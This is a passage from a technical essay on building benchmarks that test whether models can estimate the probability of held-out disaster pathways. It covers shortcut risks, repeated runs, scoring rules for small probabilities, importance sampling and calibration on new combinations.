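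| Method | Estimate in the first world | Estimate in the second world |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the missing pathway as impossible | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the storm pathway to water failure | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |
| Copy the drought pathway to blackout | 0.0005 | 0.00025 |
| Combine the three known pathways correctly | 0.0002 | 0.000005 |

In the first world, copying gives an answer only two to two and a half times too high, which is hard to distinguish from an imprecise calculation. In the second, the copied answer is at least 40 times too high. A designer can produce a world like the second by making droughts much less likely than storms to cause the supplier to fail, and supplier failures much less likely to cut off the water than to cause a blackout. Copying was a real concern in gSCAN, where almost all of the improvement came from adding one adverb that mirrored "cautiously".

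Tests of pretrained models also need invented names, because T5's score on COGS fell by 14 to 19 points when made-up strings replaced the held-out words. But if "drought" becomes "dorvin" and the simulated event still dries out fields and lowers reservoirs, the model may recognize it. The designer should also invent the rules, so that in some worlds a drought makes the supplier safer. A model that relies on general knowledge will then do well only in the worlds that resemble the real one. Kang and colleagues avoided the problem by training their video networks from scratch.

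A model that gives a wrong final answer can also have partial knowledge. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that the internal signals of video generators distinguish physically plausible events from implausible ones, even when the videos they generate break the same physical laws. The designer should therefore check the model's internal signals where possible, as well as asking the model for the probability of each link.

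### Many runs and several worlds

Ruis and colleagues obtained an average of 55 per cent on gSCAN's yellow squares over three runs, with a standard deviation of 39 points. The standard error of that average is about 23 points, which is too large for most comparisons between models. With 25 runs and the same spread, it would be about 8 points. Repeated runs can take a lot of compute. The cyclone experiment needed five runs for each of its five training sets, and each run took about a week on four graphics processors, for a total of about 700 processor-days. A small network in a simple simulated world needs far less compute, so there is little reason to run it only once.

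The designer should also hold out separate pathways for development. This lesson from COGS applies to climate models too. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) tested a neural network that imitates an ocean simulation on conditions from 6,000 years ago. The network reproduced the large-scale patterns but had difficulty with interactions deep in the ocean. Later stages of training improved its scores on standard measures without reliably improving its results on the ancient climate.

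Even a careful test in one world may not predict how models will do in another. In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Kaiser Sun, Adina Williams and Dieuwke Hupkes compared how 18 splits of four datasets rank six kinds of model. The datasets were SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider, and the last two contain questions that people wrote for databases. Agreement between two rankings runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

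| Comparison | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Same split, different random seeds | 0.76 |
| Same dataset, different kinds of split | 0.38 |
| Different datasets, same kind of split | 0.32 |
| Length splits of different datasets | 0.16 |
| All pairs of different splits | 0.22 |

Only ten of the 153 pairs of splits agreed closely, which the researchers defined as an agreement of 0.7 or more. For example, the pretrained model BART scored 78.6 per cent on COGS, close to T5's 82.9, but 0.4 per cent on SCAN's "jump" split, where T5 scored 95.0.

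Artificial data didn't fully explain the problem. Model rankings agreed better across splits of the human-written datasets (0.54) than across splits of the artificial ones (0.22), but the agreement was still far from close. The choice of dataset seems to matter slightly more than the kind of split, although the difference between 0.38 and 0.32 is small. With only six models, reversing the order of one pair changes the agreement between two rankings by 0.13.

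For a mechanism holdout, this is a reason to build several worlds instead of running many tests in one. The worlds should differ in more than their probabilities, such as in how many mechanisms they have, how the mechanisms connect and how the records describe them. If one model beats another in the world of droughts and suppliers but loses to it in a world of banks and loans, neither result justifies a general claim about which is better at estimating unprecedented disasters.

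*COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) does something similar on a smaller scale. It builds puzzles from 28 ways to change an object on a grid, such as rotating or moving it. Each change works with all the others, and none duplicates a combination of others, which closes off one kind of shortcut. Models trained on some combinations and then had to carry out new pairs or sequences of three.

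For every kind of test, the researchers made five versions with different sets of changes, in case some were easier than others. Each version had 100,000 training examples, 1,000 test examples with familiar combinations and 1,000 with new ones. Networks with about a million parameters did well on the familiar combinations but consistently failed on the new ones across the versions, so the failure is unlikely to be due to the particular changes chosen.

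## Scoring small probabilities instead of right answers

Checking for the one right answer works for the benchmarks but not for a question about a disaster, because its answer is a probability, usually a small one. In the example of the deleted disasters, the held-out pathway had a probability of 0.002 a year.

Suppose three models estimate this probability at 0.00002, 0.002 and 0.02. If they have to give a yes-or-no answer for each year, all three will predict no disaster and be right in 99.8 per cent of years. Yet the first estimate is a hundred times too low and the third is ten times too high. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that a yes-or-no score can't distinguish between forecasts on the same side of its threshold.

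### The log score

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. It is *proper* if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe, and *strictly proper* if any other report raises it. The yes-or-no score is proper but not strictly proper.

The *log score* is strictly proper. Its penalty is −ln(x), where x is the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the estimate costs on average

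p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

more per year than the true probability would. With p at 0.002, an estimate of 0.00002 costs 0.0092 − 0.0020 = 0.0072. An estimate of 0.02 costs −0.0046 + 0.0182 = 0.0136. The tenfold overestimate is nearly twice as costly as the hundredfold underestimate, and an underestimate would have to be about 2,400 times too low to cost as much.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters, because the penalty is harsh if an event happens after a forecaster called it almost impossible, and infinite if the forecaster gave it a probability of zero. But that penalty applies only in the one year in 500 when the disaster happens, while the log score penalizes the overestimate slightly in each of the other 499.

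The comparison also depends on whether errors are measured by difference or by ratio. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) shows that when two estimates differ from the true probability by the same amount, the one closer to 0.5 gets the better log score. Here, where the true probability is 0.002, the penalty for an estimate of 0.0035 is about a third of the penalty for 0.0005. When the errors are equal in ratio, the overestimate is penalized more, and the penalty for a tenfold overestimate is nearly five times that for a tenfold underestimate.

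These are averages over many years, and a short test can be misleading. The disaster never happens in 82 per cent of hundred-year periods, and in those periods the estimate of 0.00002 scores better than the true probability.

### Comparing an estimate with the truth

A designer who knows the true probability can compare estimates with it directly, most simply by taking the logarithm of the ratio of estimate to truth. In base 10, this log ratio is −2 for the hundredfold underestimate and +1 for the tenfold overestimate, so it gives both the size and the direction of the error. Squaring it gives penalties of 4 and 1, which makes the underestimate the worse error, whereas the log score penalizes the overestimate more.

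However, the squared log ratio isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose a short record leaves a model thinking that the true probability is equally likely to be 0.0002 or 0.02. The chance of disaster next year is then the average of the two, 0.0101. But the estimate with the lowest expected squared log ratio is their geometric mean, 0.002, which is about a fifth of that. A model trained on this measure would learn to understate risks whenever it was uncertain about them.

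*Itakura–Saito loss*, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, avoids this flaw. Wu and Hilton (2024) used it in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* to score estimates of how often small language models produce particular rare words or word pieces. The loss depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q, and it is proper, so the best report in the example is 0.0101.

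*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes a family of proper measures with an adjustable exponent. At 1.5, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor receive the same penalty. Higher exponents penalize underestimates more, and lower ones penalize overestimates more. An exponent of 2 gives Itakura–Saito loss, 0 gives squared error, and 1 gives nearly the same ranking as the log score when probabilities are small. The paper also adds a small constant to keep the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The table omits this constant. The table's units differ from row to row, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

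| Measure | Cost of estimating 0.00002 | Cost of estimating 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.0000039 | 0.00032 |
| Log score | 0.0072 | 0.0136 |
| Squared log ratio (base 10) | 4 | 1 |
| Adjustable measure, exponent 1.5 | 16.2 | 3.0 |
| Itakura–Saito loss | 94.4 | 1.4 |

The choice of measure can change which method scores best. Parulekar and Liu's estimation method beat or tied with an older one at an exponent of 1.5. At 2, the older method did better, because its errors were mostly overestimates. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, notes more generally that strictly proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters in different orders. A designer should therefore choose the measure before seeing any results, based on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. The signed log ratio is still worth reporting as well, because it lets readers see at once how far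 off an estimate is.

### What it costs to know the truth

Multiplying the probabilities of the mechanisms gives the exact truth only if they form a simple chain. For anything more complicated, the designer has to count disasters in a simulation. With n simulated years, the relative standard error of the count is

√((1 − p)/(n · p)).

Estimating a probability of 0.002 with an error of 10 per cent requires n to be about 50,000 years, enough for about 100 disasters. The original version of the pathway has a probability of 0.0002, so it requires about 500,000 years. An error of 30 per cent is small enough to detect a tenfold mistake, and requires only about 5,500 years at a probability of 0.002.

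Measuring an event's true probability takes many more samples as the event gets rarer. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure probabilities as low as one in a billion. Parulekar and Liu calculate that an event that rare would occur about four times in such a sample, which leaves a relative error of about 48 per cent in the measured probability. For events that rare, part of an estimator's apparent error therefore comes from the measurement it is scored against.

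*Importance sampling* needs fewer simulated years. The designer simulates a world in which the event is more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose droughts happen in half of all years instead of a tenth, and make the supplier fail half the time instead of a tenth. Since a supplier failure still cuts off the water one time in five, the disaster now happens in 5 per cent of years, and each one counts as 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of a disaster. Getting the error down to 10 per cent then takes about 1,900 simulated years instead of 50,000. The method depends on knowing what leads to the event. In Parulekar and Liu's tests, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs because its search found no input that produced them. The designer of a mechanism holdout built the pathway and so knows which events to make more common.

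### Whether models notice a new combination

A bad estimate does less harm if the model reports low confidence in it. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. Most recent studies find that models become overconfident on new combinations or new kinds of familiar things.

The closest parallel to a mechanism holdout comes from biology. In *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?*, Gao (2026) studied models that predict how a cell responds to changes in two genes, after training that included each gene alone but not the pair. Standard warning signals, which measure how far an input is from the training data, worked poorly because both genes were familiar. For a neural network called GEARS, the rank correlation with actual error was 0.29 for distance to the nearest training examples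 and −0.08 for another common distance measure. Disagreement between separately trained copies of the network did little better, at 0.35.

Gao instead added the measured effects of the two single genes and compared the model's prediction with the sum. The difference between them correlated with the model's error at 0.98. But GEARS was a favourable case for this method. It was less accurate than the simple sum in all 75 evaluations, so its departures from the sum were mostly mistakes. When Gao measured errors only on the 20 most affected genes, the difference's score for picking out bad predictions fell from 0.99 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

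For a disaster estimator, the product of its link estimates could serve the same purpose as Gao's sum, though the correct overall estimate may differ from that product if the links interact.

*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) tested image-recognition networks on new subtypes of familiar categories, such as a ship for a network that had learned "vehicle" from cars and aeroplanes. A ship is a new member of a category rather than a new combination, but the network still has to extend what it has learned. On most datasets, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 percentage points, while confidence fell by only 7 to 16. Confidence fell much more when familiar images were blurred or otherwise degraded until accuracy dropped by the same amount.

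Adjusting confidence on familiar examples didn't solve the problem. On the largest dataset, it reduced one network's calibration error from 2.5 to 1.4 points for familiar kinds, but the error for new kinds was still 17.8 points, down from 21.7. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a tuned model that was underconfident on the classes it had trained on and overconfident on new ones, so a single adjustment could do harm. Variety in training helped, as it had with accuracy on SCAN and CLEVR. When Su and colleagues kept the number of images per category fixed and raised the number of kinds from one to four, the calibration gap between familiar and new kinds shrank from 31 to 23 points.

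Language models also overestimate their accuracy on combined tasks. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) asked 16 models to predict their own success on 112 tasks that each needed skills from two domains. Every model's average confidence was above 73 per cent, but its accuracy was below 54 per cent. The models may have seen similar combinations in pretraining, so this is evidence about combined tasks in general rather than held-out ones.

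More training data may not make a model better at flagging what it hasn't seen. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) explains that a model's uncertainty about its parameters shrinks as training data grows, even though unfamiliar kinds of input still exist. A model trained on a million simulated years could have no uncertainty about its parameters and still give no warning about a pathway that none of those years included.

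Some results are more encouraging. *PRESCRIBE* (2025) describes a gene model whose confidence fell clearly as the number of unseen genes in a pair rose from zero to two, though this shows sensitivity to new genes, not to new pairings of known ones. *Neural-Symbolic Inference for Robust Autoregressive Graph Parsing via Compositional Uncertainty Quantification* (Lin, Liu and Shang, 2023) covers semantic parsing, the translation of sentences into formal meanings. It found that low confidence still marked a T5 parser's errors on unfamiliar types of text. Where the parser was least sure of part of an answer, it was right less than half the time. But calibration can depend on the task. In *Calibrated Interpretation*, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022) found most models fairly well calibrated when they translated requests to a digital assistant, but poorly calibrated when they wrote database queries.

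A model's internal representations may also help predict errors that its stated confidence misses. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on SCAN and measured how much the representations of words such as "jump" and "twice" overlapped. The models were more likely to get a command wrong when the representations of its words overlapped more, and the researchers could predict this without running the commands. Designers could try measuring the overlap between a pathway's links before asking a model for the pathway's probability.

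### Leaving room for unknown causes

The designer can score an allowance for mechanisms that never appear in the record, such as the solar storm, by asking for a probability for each known pathway, one for "another cause" and one for no disaster. The log score then uses the probability given to the outcome that happened. *A Proper Scoring Rule for Validation of Competing Risks Models* (2021) extends the log score in a similar way to events with several competing causes and shows that it remains strictly proper. Scoring only the total probability of water failure would not separate the allowance from the probabilities of the known pathways.

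The easiest mistake is to test a model only on worlds where an unknown cause exists. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that if evaluators score only the cases where an extreme event happened, forecasters score better by exaggerating its probability. Testing only worlds with an unknown cause would likewise reward a model that always warns of one.

Suppose instead that one world in ten has a hidden pathway that causes a disaster with a probability of 0.02 a year. The model receives a 50-year record from each world, and the test uses every world whose record shows no disaster from an unknown cause. The probability that a hidden pathway causes no disaster in 50 years is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 per cent, so about 3.9 per cent of the test worlds have one. The model should therefore assign a probability of 0.039 × 0.02, or about 0.00078 a year, to a disaster from an unknown cause. The table gives the average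 loss in log score compared with knowing each world's true probability.

| Allowance for another cause | Worlds with a hidden pathway | Worlds without one | All test worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.178 | 0.000001 | 0.0069 |
| 0.00078 | 0.046 | 0.0008 | 0.0025 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.019 |

A test rewards a model for assigning the right probability to a hidden pathway when it includes worlds with and without one in their natural proportions. If every test world has a hidden pathway, the model scores best by always assigning a high probability, and if none does, by assigning almost no probability. The model can learn the natural proportions only if its training worlds come from the same mixture and some of their later histories reveal hidden pathways.

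A model could still do well by memorizing 0.00078 and always answering with it, so the designer should vary the evidence. If half of all worlds have a hidden pathway, the right allowance after 50 quiet years rises to about 0.0053. If the proportion stays at one in ten but the quiet record lasts 200 years, it falls to about 0.00004. A model that has only learned to be cautious will give much the same number for all these worlds instead of adjusting its allowance to the evidence.
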